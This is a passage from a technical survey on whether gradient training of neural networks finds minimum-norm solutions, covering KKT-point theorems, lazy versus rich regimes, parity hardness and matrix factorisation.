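where n is the number of examples, α is the smaller slope of the leaky ReLU, R is now the ratio of the longest input to the shortest, and the last maximum is over pairs of different inputs.

The proof starts from the stationarity condition for neuron j,

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is the slope of the leaky ReLU on example i, between α and 1. Take the inner product with one of the inputs, xₖ. The term with i = k contains ‖xₖ‖², and the others contain only the small products xᵢ·xₖ. Frei and colleagues show that every multiplier λᵢ lies between 1/(2 max‖x‖²) and 3/(2α² min‖x‖²). With these bounds, the condition on the data is exactly what makes the term with i = k outweigh all the others together.

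So wⱼ·xₖ has the same sign as aⱼyₖ. This fixes the activation's slope for every neuron on every example, and all neurons with the same outgoing sign have the same weights. The problem reduces to a convex one with two unknown vectors, so any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global minimum. The argument works only for α > 0, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that some of their conclusions fail there.

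For random Gaussian inputs to meet this condition, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as n², and the constants are large. With α = ½, 100 examples and inputs of equal length, the cosine between any two inputs can be at most 1/2,400. By a rough calculation, Gaussian inputs need about 90 million dimensions to satisfy that limit. The condition is only sufficient, so the conclusion may hold much more widely.

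The resulting network has a linear decision boundary, even if the labels follow a nonlinear rule. A linear boundary is ideal for two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. But suppose there are four clusters, centered at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂ with μ₁ and μ₂ perpendicular, and the class depends on whether an input comes from the ±μ₁ pair or the ±μ₂ pair. In sufficiently high dimension the data still satisfy the condition, so training finds the unique cheapest classifier. Like every linear classifier on these data, it gets half the new inputs wrong.

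### Symmetric data

Lyu and colleagues trained both layers of a leaky ReLU network with m neurons, where m is at least two. They assumed that a linear classifier can separate the data and that for every example (x, y) the training set also contains (−x, −y). If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow reaches the largest margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 50% for two neurons and 99.8% for ten. The proof also requires some technical conditions on the data and on the uniqueness of the training path.

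The symmetry makes the cheapest classifier linear. Give each neuron (w, a) a partner (−w, −a). The pair computes

aσ(w·x) − aσ(−w·x) = (1 + α) a w·x,

where σ is now the leaky ReLU. On symmetric data, Lyu and colleagues show that replacing neurons with such pairs never lowers the normalised margin.

To show that training finds this classifier, they divide it into three phases. Near zero, each neuron follows

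dw/dt ≈ aμ and da/dt ≈ w·μ,

where μ is proportional to the average of yᵢxᵢ. The solution of these equations grows exponentially along (μ/‖μ‖, 1) or its negative, and every other component is soon negligible by comparison. The neurons therefore form two groups that point in opposite directions. The success probability comes from this step, because the argument fails if all the neurons join the same group.

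In the second phase, the network behaves like one with two neurons. Lyu and colleagues prove that these neurons turn towards the maximum-margin linear separator and its negative. This comparison holds only for a limited time, so for the third phase they show that once the weights are large and close enough to a direction of locally maximal margin, training keeps that margin forever.

Small starting weights are essential because symmetric datasets can have KKT points with less than the maximum margin. The symmetry requirement is also restrictive. Adding a negated copy of every example makes a dataset symmetric, but the new labels are right only if the true rule gives x and −x opposite labels, as a linear classifier through the origin does.

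Lyu and colleagues also describe a result by Phuong and Lampert that, for ordinary ReLU networks, all KKT directions have the largest margin if every training example is a perfect linear separator by itself.

### Inputs on a line

When each input is a single number, a KKT point can generalise well without being the cheapest. In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks with biases on the hidden neurons. They showed that if the labels change at most r times along the line, the network at any KKT point that gradient flow reaches has at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, whatever its width.

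Part of the reason is visible in the stationarity conditions. For a neuron vⱼσ(wⱼx + bⱼ), they are

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i activates the neuron and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron's kink is at −bⱼ/wⱼ, so vⱼ cancels. All neurons that the same examples activate have their kink in the same place, and extra neurons don't add extra kinks. Safran and colleagues then show, by a longer argument, that the number of kinks between two label changes is at most a constant.

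A function with few pieces can't fit arbitrary labels on many points. In Safran and colleagues' generalisation bound, the number of examples needed for an error of ε is proportional to (r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This number doesn't depend on the network's width. Their bound on the number of pieces is loose for small r. It allows 99 pieces for a single label change, because they chose a simple proof over good constants.

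These KKT points need not have the smallest norm. For example, with inputs −4 and 4, both labeled +1, training can end at the constant function 1, even though a network that computes |x|/4 also fits both points and has half the squared norm.

Training also has to reach a low enough loss. Safran and colleagues prove that it will, with high probability, if the network is wide and the hidden weights start large. For inputs between −1 and 1 with one label change in the middle, their theorem guarantees this with 90% probability if the network has about 38,000 neurons, however many examples there are.

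### How hard is it to find the minimum?

Using a distribution over neurons makes the norm problem convex, but the problem then has one unknown for every direction. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives a convex problem with finitely many unknowns that is equivalent to minimizing the squared error of a two-layer ReLU network plus a penalty on ‖θ‖². As the penalty's weight shrinks to zero, the solutions approach the minimum-norm interpolators. The method extends to other convex losses.

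On a fixed training set, each neuron is active on some examples and inactive on the rest. For neurons with the same activation pattern, the output on the training set is linear in the incoming weights. Training can therefore be written as a convex problem with two unknown vectors for each pattern, one for positive and one for negative outgoing weights, and constraints that make each vector produce its own pattern. The penalty becomes the sum of the vectors' lengths. With n training examples, d inputs and P patterns, there are 2dP unknowns and 2nP constraints. The convex problem has the same minimum as the original if the network has at least as many neurons as the convex solution has nonzero vectors, and there is always a solution with at most n + 1 nonzero vectors.

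If the training inputs span r dimensions, then

P ≤ 2 Σ_{k<r} C(n − 1, k),

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n − 1 objects. For 100 examples, this is 200 in two dimensions and about 3.8 trillion in ten. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time by a constant times d³r³(n/r)^(3r), which is polynomial in n for fixed r but exponential in r.

They remark that this exponential dependence can't be avoided unless P = NP (P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve), and cite a theorem of Boob and colleagues about networks with two hidden neurons. Limiting a network to two neurons makes the problem harder by removing the convexity, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the problem is hard for wide networks. But testing for a global minimum is difficult for wide networks too, because it requires maximising G over all directions, and G isn't concave. Pilanci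 and Ergen, citing Bach, say that no efficient algorithm is known for the similar problem of choosing the best neuron to add.

### The argument from parities

A different argument concerns gradient methods directly. Let every input consist of d bits, each +1 or −1. A parity is the product of some chosen subset of the bits, and the learner doesn't know which subset. The argument has three premises:

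1. Parities have low representation cost.
2. Given enough examples, every lowest-cost fit predicts the parity well on new inputs.
3. A gradient method with noise can't learn an unknown parity in a reasonable number of steps.

If all three hold, a noisy gradient method can't efficiently find the lowest-cost fit to these data, because finding it would mean learning the parity.

Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022) proved in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* that the cheapest two-layer network that computes the parity of all d bits has a cost proportional to d, where the cost excludes biases and an added linear function. The obvious network uses only the sum of the bits, and its output zigzags between +1 and −1 as the sum changes. Any network whose output varies along only one direction of the input, as this one's does, costs at least d^1.5/(2√2).

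The cheaper network averages over many directions. For even d and a vector w with entries ±1, the bump

σ(w·x + 1) − 2σ(w·x) + σ(w·x − 1)

is 1 if x agrees with w in exactly half the bits, and 0 for every other x. All inputs with w·x = 0 have the same parity, so with the right sign the bump is correct on these inputs and silent on the rest. It costs 4√d. A given input satisfies w·x = 0 for a fraction of about 0.8/√d of all the vectors w. Averaging the bumps and dividing by this fraction gives the parity exactly, at a cost of about 5d. For 100 bits that is about 500, against about 2,000 for the zigzag. This construction uses an exponential number of neurons, but Ardeshir and colleagues show that about d^1.5 neurons are enough to approximate the parity at a similar cost.

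They also proved that with a large enough multiple of d³ random examples, every lowest-cost fit predicts the parity well once its outputs are clipped to between −1 and 1. Their theorem covers fits that equal ±1 on the training set, but a standard margin bound gives the same d³ for classification. With far fewer than d² examples, the lowest-cost fits are nearly useless, because the network can fit the sample at a lower cost than it needs to compute anything close to the parity. About d examples are enough to determine the subset, so even when minimising the cost works, it needs far more examples than necessary to learn parities.

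**No signal in the gradient.** For a label y = ±1, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)) equals a function of f alone minus yf/2. If g is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight, the only part of the average gradient that depends on the chosen subset S is therefore −½E[χ_S g], where χ_S is the parity and E is the average over all inputs. The 2^d parities form an orthonormal basis for functions of d bits, so

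Σ_S E[χ_S g]² = E[g²].

A typical subset accounts for only 2^(−d) of this sum, so for 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is about 10⁻¹⁵ times the typical size of g. With independent random noise of one part in a million on each weight, a network with a million weights would need about 10¹² steps before one could tell from the training path which subset produced the labels.

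This bound doesn't cover gradient flow on a fixed training set, which has no such noise. The gradient there differs from the average over all inputs, but the difference comes from the sample, which determines the subset. The bound also doesn't contradict the infinite-width theorem, because that theorem allows unlimited time.

Some efficient algorithms can learn parities. Gaussian elimination, for example, finds the subset quickly from noiseless examples. To reach a conclusion about all efficient training methods, we need functions with low representation cost that no efficient algorithm can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, intersections of many half-spaces are an example, so no efficient method finds the minimum-norm classifier on every dataset.

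### Are natural data easier?

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that nobody trains image classifiers on parities or encrypted messages. A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy in typical cases, and the theorems about special data show that easy cases exist. Pilanci and Ergen's convex problem also stays manageable when the inputs span few dimensions. They give the example of convolutional filters, since a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights for each input channel.

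The evidence from realistic data is thin. In *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024) trained networks to separate two Gaussian classes with the same mean but different correlations, modelled on those of real datasets. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and the activation z² fitted all 100,000 training examples and classified 99.9% of new ones correctly, and its outputs were close to those of the best possible classifier. In a harder version with 200,000 examples, a similar network classified 91.1% of new examples correctly, again close to the best possible classifier. But it fitted only 91.3% of the training data, so the theorem about KKT points doesn't apply to it.

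These networks classified well, but Cohen and colleagues didn't compare the networks' norms with the minimum. Pilanci and Ergen compared ordinary training with solving their convex problem. They report that training can end above the global minimum of the penalised loss, and that solving the convex problem with only a random sample of the activation patterns often did better than training. The dual of their problem also gives a lower bound on the minimum, which could be used to measure how far a trained two-layer network is from it.

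## Regression: the outcome depends on the starting weights

The theorems about KKT points don't cover regression. In linear classification the weights grow so large that their starting values become negligible, but with the squared error they stop at a finite point. That is why the earlier linear model that started at (2, −1) ended at (3, 1) instead of the shortest solution, (1, 2).

A theorem about regression therefore has to follow the weights throughout training. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, point out that classification is easier. In the classification problems that theorists had solved, the network gets every training example right after a short early phase, and the general theorem applies from then on.

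### A penalty that changes with the starting scale

The clearest picture of what the start does comes from a model that computes only linear functions. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

with every uᵢ and vᵢ starting at the same value α. This is a two-layer diagonal network with balanced weights, in which each input has one path for positive and one for negative contributions. The model computes a linear function with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², which are all zero at the start.

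Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ,

so uᵢ = αe^(zᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(−zᵢ), where zᵢ is −2 times the integral of gᵢ over time. The coefficients are then

βᵢ = α²(e^(2zᵢ) − e^(−2zᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(2zᵢ).

The vector g is always a combination of the training inputs, and so is z. In an ordinary linear model that starts at zero, the coefficients themselves are such a combination, but here it is the numbers arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). A perfect fit with this property minimises

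Q_α(β) = Σᵢ ∫₀^(βᵢ) arcsinh(s/2α²) ds

among all perfect fits, because Q_α is convex and its gradient has exactly these entries.

For coefficients much smaller than α², arcsinh is nearly linear and Q_α is proportional to Σβᵢ², the squared ℓ₂ norm. For coefficients much larger than α², the main term is log(1/α²)·Σ|βᵢ|, a multiple of the ℓ₁ norm. Changing the starting scale alone can therefore shift the penalty from one norm to the other.

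The training data is again the single input (1, 2) with label 5. On the new input (1, 0), the ℓ₂ solution (1, 2) predicts 1 and the ℓ₁ solution (0, 2.5) predicts 0. The trained model predicts 1.00 for α = 10, 0.92 for α = 1, 0.16 for α = 0.1 and 0.016 for α = 0.01.

Convergence to the ℓ₁ solution can be far slower than this. If the input is (1, 1.1) and the label is 1.1, fitting the label with either coefficient alone takes almost the same ℓ₁ norm, and α has to be about 10⁻¹¹ before the first coefficient falls to 1% of the second. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a polynomially large α is always enough to come close to the ℓ₂ solution, but that some problems need an exponentially small α to come close to the ℓ₁ solution. They suggest this is one reason the small-start limit had been hard to show in experiments on matrix factorisation.

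The scale of the starting weights matters for generalisation when only a few inputs are relevant. If the true rule uses r of d inputs, the ℓ₁ solution predicts well from a number of examples proportional to r log d, whereas the ℓ₂ solution needs a number proportional to d. But training starts more slowly from smaller weights, because zero weights are a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the best choice is the largest α at which the solution still generalises. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard starting weights were close to the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour.

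In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, but in the model of Woodworth and colleagues it does not always do so. They calculated the penalty that choosing the nearest fit would imply for their model. This penalty agrees with Q_α for very large and very small α but not in between, and it approaches the ℓ₁ norm much faster than Q_α does as α shrinks.

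### Lazy training

The large-α end of this range is an example of the lazy regime, or kernel regime. Training is lazy if the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is a linear model in θ, with the fixed vector ∇f_θ₀(x) as its features. Training then amounts to a kernel method and ends at the parameters nearest to θ₀ that fit the data perfectly. The neurons' weight vectors hardly change direction, so the network doesn't learn new features.

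A rough calculation shows why weights that start large move little relative to their size. In a homogeneous network of order L, multiplying the starting weights by α multiplies the gradient of the output by α^(L−1). To change the outputs by a fixed amount, the weights must therefore move a distance proportional to 1/α^(L−1), which is proportional to 1/α^L relative to their size. In a two-layer network, starting with weights ten times as large makes the relative movement a hundred times smaller. The calculation requires outputs that start near zero, which one can arrange by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight.

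Width has a similar effect. For products of two matrices with inner width k, Woodworth and colleagues find that the boundary is at starting outputs of order 1/√k. A wide enough model can therefore be lazy even if its outputs start close to zero.

The implicit bias of lazy training comes from the starting weights rather than from the representation cost. In the diagonal model with unequal starting weights, the large-α penalty is Σβᵢ²/cᵢ², where cᵢ is the relative size of the starting weights for input i, so coefficients with larger starting weights are penalized less. In the small-α limit, the penalty is the ℓ₁ norm for any values of cᵢ.

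For ReLU networks with one input and very many neurons, Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, describe the lazy solution exactly. Let h be the difference between the function after training and the function before it. Among all h that correct the errors on the training examples, gradient flow picks the one that minimises

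∫ h''(x)²/p(x) dx

plus two terms that depend mainly on the slopes at the ends. Here p is the density of the neurons' kinks at the start, so bending is cheap where there are many kinks. The representation cost contains ∫|f''| instead, and squaring makes a large difference. If the slope changes by 1 over an interval of length ε, the integral of |f''| is 1 for every ε, while the integral of (f'')² is 1/ε. A lazy network therefore fits smooth curves and avoids sharp kinks, which the representation cost doesn't penalise.

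For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) asks how the final bias can be independent of the starting scale when that scale decides whether training is lazy. In Chizat and Bach's run with large starting weights, the classifier left the kernel solution later in training, which suggests an answer. With the squared loss, training stops once the network fits the data, so a network that reaches the kernel solution stays there.

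### Small weights and the wrong norm

For small starting weights, the result for two-layer diagonal networks is consistent with the hypothesis, because the representation cost of these networks is the ℓ₁ norm, up to a constant factor. With three or more layers, the result contradicts the hypothesis. The representation cost of a diagonal network of depth L is proportional to Σ|βᵢ|^(2/L), but Woodworth and colleagues prove that gradient flow from vanishingly small, equal weights still minimises Σ|βᵢ| at every depth, which they call surprising.

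Two training examples are enough for the outcome to depend on the starting weights. The first has input (1, −1, 0) and label 0, and the second has input (5, 0, 2) and label 5. The coefficients that fit both exactly are (1 − s, 1 − s, 2.5s) for any number s. The table compares two of these fits at depth three.

| Coefficients | Σ\|βᵢ\| | Σ\|βᵢ\|^(2/3) | Prediction on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
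| (0, 0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 1.84 | 2.5 |

Training from tiny weights ends at (1, 1, 0), but (0, 0, 2.5) has the lowest representation cost, and an explicit penalty on ‖θ‖² that shrinks to zero would favour it. So for regression, the hypothesis fails even in a linear network whose starting weights are all non-zero. Greater depth helps in one respect, because with three or more layers a polynomially small α is enough to come close to the ℓ₁ solution.

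### One ReLU neuron

Perhaps training a ReLU network minimises some other function of the weights, if not their norm. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ruled this out for a single neuron, f(x) = σ(w·x), whose weights start at zero. (They take the slope of the ReLU at zero to be positive, since the neuron would otherwise never move.)

Their training set has three examples:

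- input (3, −1, 0) with label 16,
- input (4, 2, 0) with label 18,
- input (0, γ, γ) with label 0, for some γ ≥ 0.

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s ≤ 0, because the neuron then outputs zero on the last example. The shortest of these solutions has s = 0. Training reaches it when γ = 0, but ends with s at about −0.04 when γ = 1 and about −0.21 when γ = 5.

At the start, the first two examples push w₂ up. This makes the neuron active on the third example, whose label is 0, so that example pushes w₂ and w₃ down. Later the first two examples pull w₂ towards −1, and the neuron becomes inactive on the third. From then on, w₃ keeps the value it has reached. For γ = 5 the squared norm is 26.04, only slightly above the minimum of 26, but the difference is enough for an impossibility proof.

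Suppose training always ended at a perfect fit that minimises some function ℛ(w). Every point (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 is a perfect fit for every γ, and training can end at several of these points, so ℛ must take the same minimal value at all of those end points. Rotating or rescaling the data rotates or rescales the end point in the same way, so ℛ(w) = ℛ(w + v) whenever v is perpendicular to w and its length is a certain fixed fraction of w's.

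Such perpendicular steps can take two nearby vectors of equal length to a common point, so ℛ can depend only on the length of w. Each step also makes the vector longer by a fixed factor, so ℛ has the same value at a whole sequence of growing lengths. Because ℛ(w) is no larger than the value at any point further along each perpendicular line, the values at the lengths in between can't differ either. So ℛ is constant everywhere except possibly at zero, and minimising it gives no information about where training ends.

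The proof leaves two ways out, which Vardi and Shamir point to themselves. The function could depend on the training data as well as on the weights, or it could describe the outcome only approximately. For one neuron they proved an approximate result. Let w* be any weights that fit the data perfectly. Under gradient flow,

d(½‖w − w*‖²)/dt = −Σᵢ [σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ)] σ′(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ).

The ReLU never decreases, so the difference in square brackets can't have the opposite sign to the last factor. Every term of the sum is therefore at least zero, and the distance to w* never grows. If training starts at zero and reaches a perfect fit w, then

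‖w‖ ≤ ‖w − w*‖ + ‖w*‖ ≤ 2‖w*‖.

If w* is the shortest weight vector that fits the data, the final weights are at most twice as long as w*, so their squared norm is at most four times the minimum. For an activation that always increases, such as the leaky ReLU, the final weights have exactly the minimum norm, because each label fixes the value of w·xᵢ and the problem reduces to linear regression.

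*Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (Lee, Sim and Ye, 2022) shows how the size of the starting weights determines which examples a neuron keeps fitting. It assumes non-negative inputs and positive labels. The neuron becomes inactive on example i only if its weights cross the plane w·xᵢ = 0, which is yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ away from w*. The weights never move farther from w*, so if they start on the active side and closer to w* than that distance, they never cross the plane. If this holds for every example, the neuron trains exactly like a linear model. A neuron that starts with very large weights can overshoot the labels, and the correction may make it inactive on some examples. Training can then stop without fitting those examples.

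Vardi and Shamir extended the impossibility result to a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = aσ(w·x), in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. Balancedness means that training must end at weights with a = ‖w‖, and they show that any ℛ must be constant on the nonzero weights of this form. The proof relies on an assumption about the limit, which they support with simulations that start from values between 1 and 10⁻⁵. If the assumption holds, training can't always minimise ‖θ‖² in two-layer ReLU networks, since ‖θ‖² isn't constant on these weights. Training could still minimise it in wide networks or for particular kinds of data.

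### Inputs at right angles

The kind of data that theorists have studied most closely is a set of n inputs at right angles to each other, all of length 1. In a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) with the average squared error, gradient flow then gives

d(wⱼ·xᵢ)/dt = (1/n)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ).

Only example i changes a neuron's response to xᵢ. If that response is negative, the slope of the ReLU is zero, so the response never changes. The starting weights therefore limit which examples each neuron can help fit.

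The smallest possible norm is easy to find for these data. One neuron can fit all the positive labels if aw equals the sum of yᵢxᵢ over those examples. When it is balanced, its squared norm is 2√(Σyᵢ²), and it outputs zero on all the other examples. A second neuron does the same for the negative labels, and together they give

½‖θ‖² = √(Σ₊ yᵢ²) + √(Σ₋ yᵢ²),

where the sums run over the positive and the negative labels. No perfect fit has a smaller norm.

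With 64 inputs, half labeled +1 and half −1, this is 2√32, so ‖θ‖² ≈ 22.6. A network with a separate neuron for each example has ‖θ‖² = 128. The two networks also compute different functions. If x₁ and x₂ are two of the inputs labeled +1, the network with two neurons outputs 0 on x₁ − x₂ because their contributions cancel inside the neuron, while the network with 64 neurons outputs 1.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2022 that gradient flow finds the smallest-norm network that fits the data as the starting weights shrink to zero. They assume balanced starting weights, non-zero labels, and different sums of squares for the positive and the negative labels. They also assume the starting network has a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on every positive example, and one with a negative output weight that is active on every negative example. The ±1 example has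 equal sums of squares, so it illustrates the costs but not the theorem.

Early in training, all neurons stay tiny but change direction, and those that meet the initialization condition align with the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples whose labels share their sign. If the positive labels have the larger sum of squares, the neurons aligned with them grow first and fit them, while the others remain near zero. The loss then hardly changes for a while because the weights are near a saddle point. Next, the neurons for the negative labels grow, and then the weights converge quickly.

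Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion trained a network of 60 neurons with biases on the inputs −0.5 and 2, with labels −1 and +1. A straight line fits these two points, but the trained function had two kinks. With the biases included in the penalty, ½‖θ‖² is 1.34 for the trained network and at least 2 for any network that computes the line.

The condition on the starting weights is necessary as well as sufficient. When the inputs are orthogonal, a random neuron is active on each one independently with probability ½. If 32 inputs have positive labels, the chance that a neuron is active on all of them and also has a positive output weight is 2⁻³³, about 1 in 8.6 billion. The width therefore has to grow exponentially with n for the condition to be likely to hold.

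### How many neurons does a perfect fit need?

A perfect fit by itself requires far fewer neurons. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that a width proportional to log n is enough. Each example needs at least one neuron that starts out active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both requirements with probability ¼, so the chance that some example has no such neuron among m is at most

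n(¾)^m.

For 64 examples, 31 neurons bring this below 1%. Dana and colleagues show that once an example has a suitable neuron, at least one neuron is always active on it, and that this keeps the loss falling until it reaches zero. The starting weights can have any scale, but each neuron's output weight must be at least as large as its incoming weights.

The theorem also covers random inputs that are only nearly at right angles, if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times n². That condition seems much stricter than necessary. In experiments with 100 dimensions, networks of logarithmic width usually fitted up to about 2,900 examples and almost never more than 3,100.

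Dana and colleagues don't address the norm of the final weights. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues showed in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025) that on n examples at right angles to each other, a network with fewer than about 2ⁿ neurons fails, with high probability, to reach the smallest norm. The exact exponent depends on the labels. If they all have the same sign, a suitable neuron has to be active on all n examples, but if half have each sign, it has to be active on only n/2.

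They also proved a converse for general data, using the regions of weight space in which no neuron switches on or off on any training example. If the width is at least about min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, nearly all of these regions contain a minimum-norm solution, and the problem restricted to such a region has no other local minima. The proof uses a version of the coupon collector's problem. Some minimum-norm network uses at most n + 1 neurons, each with its own activation pattern, and a random region contains that network if its neurons have all of those patterns among them. There are at most about min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) possible patterns, so roughly that many neurons are enough to include the right ones.

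This is less extreme for data in few dimensions, since nᵈ is 10,000 for 100 examples in two dimensions. But the theorem gives the number of regions, not their sizes, and it doesn't determine which region training ends in. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues stress that the theorem is mainly informative for large starting weights. Training from small weights can still end at a fit with more than the minimum norm, and on some correlated data it tends to produce fits with few active neurons instead.

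### Neurons that switch on one at a time

So with between log n and 2ⁿ neurons, training fits the data but doesn't find the network with the smallest norm that does. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* calculates how much larger the norm is by tracking the weights throughout training, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero.

Suppose a network has two neurons with positive output weights, and the data are four inputs at right angles to each other, all with label 1. Neuron A starts active on examples 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B on examples 3 and 4. While both neurons are tiny, each turns towards the sum of its own examples and grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the length of that sum. The length is √3 for A and √2 for B, so A reaches full size first and fits its three examples almost at once. By then B is 82% of the way to full size on a logarithmic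 scale. Since A already fits example 3, B turns towards example 4 and grows more slowly, because the length is now 1, until it fits that example too.

Neuron A ends with a squared norm of 2√3 and neuron B with 2, for a total of about 5.46. A single neuron active on all four examples would need a squared norm of only 4, and four separate neurons would need a total of 8.

The same process runs in larger networks. The loss stays almost constant while the remaining neurons grow from near zero. Then one of them reaches full size, fits all the examples it can and stops changing, and the others begin to fit the examples that are left. A short algorithm calculates which neuron grows next, and when, from the starting directions and the labels, without training the network.

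The paper tests this by training six neurons on 64 inputs at right angles to each other, with the absolute values of Gaussian random numbers as labels. Each neuron's incoming weights start with a length of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷, so the program has to store the logarithm of the scale separately. The first neuron reaches full size after about 507,000 epochs. The loss falls in sudden steps, at the times the algorithm predicts.

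A rough calculation shows why the norm stays moderate. A random neuron is active on about half of the examples that are still unfitted, so with n labels of +1, the successive neurons fit about n/2, n/4, n/8 examples and so on. Half the squared norm is then about

√(n/2) + √(n/4) + √(n/8) + ⋯ ≈ 2.4√n,

compared with a minimum of √n. The theorem gives a weaker constant. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative labels,

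½‖θ‖² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) · max|yᵢ|.

If all the labels are ±1, this is five times the minimum. For the 64 examples above, it allows a squared norm of 113, not much below the 128 for separate neurons. The guarantee is also asymptotic. The probability that it fails shrinks like e^(−c·k^(1/8)), where k is the smaller of n₊ and n₋ and c is an unspecified constant. Even for k = 100 million, k^(1/8) is only 10. The simulations are more encouraging, since the squared norm grows in proportion to √n, as the minimum does.

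Another experiment suggests that wider networks come closer to the minimum, although the bound doesn't show this. On 32 examples with small starting weights, the squared norm approached the minimum as the width increased. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a widely used software library, the squared norm kept rising with width.

Part of that rise comes from the starting weights rather than the learned function. For m neurons, the default starting weights have an expected squared norm of about m/3, while the minimum needed to fit these data is around 16. Beyond about 50 neurons, the network therefore starts above that minimum. The experiment doesn't separate this excess from any increase in the learned function's representation cost.

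### Nearly orthogonal data

Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. For such data, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (March 2026) shows that training ends near the minimum-norm solution without reaching it. The result covers networks with one or two neurons, where the output weights are fixed at ±1 and only the incoming weights are trained. Unlike most of the work on regression, the paper analyses gradient descent with small but finite steps.

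The labels can be arbitrary as long as their absolute values lie between two positive constants. If the features are independent with equal variance, the dimension d must be at least a large constant times n², and this constant grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest absolute values of the labels. If the variances are unequal, similar conditions apply to two measures of effective dimension.

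The distance between the trained weights and the minimum-norm solution is of order

√(n/‖λ‖₁),

where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the variances in all directions. The paper proves both an upper and a lower bound of this order. For features with variance 1, the sum is d, so the distance is about √(n/d). With 100 examples and a million dimensions, that is 0.01, up to a constant.

Whether this counts as close depends on the length of the minimum-norm solution. With variance 1, each input has length about √d. To produce labels of size 1 on n nearly perpendicular inputs of that length, the weights need length about √(n/d). The gap and the solution therefore shrink at the same rate, so the bound doesn't show that the gap becomes small relative to the solution.

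On a new random input, both sets of weights give outputs of around √(n/d), which is close to zero. The theorem allows labels that have no relation to the inputs. With such labels there is nothing to generalise, so being near the minimum norm can't help.

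## Norm or rank: what training from small weights seems to minimise

The regression results so far compare the trained network's norm with the smallest possible norm. But training might come close to that minimum only because it keeps some other quantity low, most likely rank, the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Linear networks with several outputs are useful for comparing the two, because the norm and rank of what they compute are both easy to calculate.

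### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In matrix completion, we know some entries of a matrix and have to predict the rest. One method, matrix factorisation, is to write the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁ and run gradient descent on both factors to reduce the squared error on the known entries. This amounts to training a two-layer linear network, with the known entries as training data and the unknown ones as test data. If the factors' dimensions are large enough for the product to equal any matrix, infinitely many choices of W fit the known entries.

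The representation cost of W in this network is 2(s₁ + s₂ + ⋯), where the sᵢ are the singular values of W and their sum is its nuclear norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights ends at the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. For this architecture, that is the same as conjecturing that training finds the fit with the lowest representation cost.

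In one experiment, the task was to recover a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has 1,275 free entries, so the measurements alone don't determine it. Gradient descent with small steps and small starting weights still recovered it well, and the nuclear norm of the result was almost the smallest possible.

They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. In those coordinates, training from a multiple of the identity matrix changes only the eigenvalues of W, so the problem is the same as training a diagonal network. The ℓ₁ norm that this training minimises is then the nuclear norm of W.

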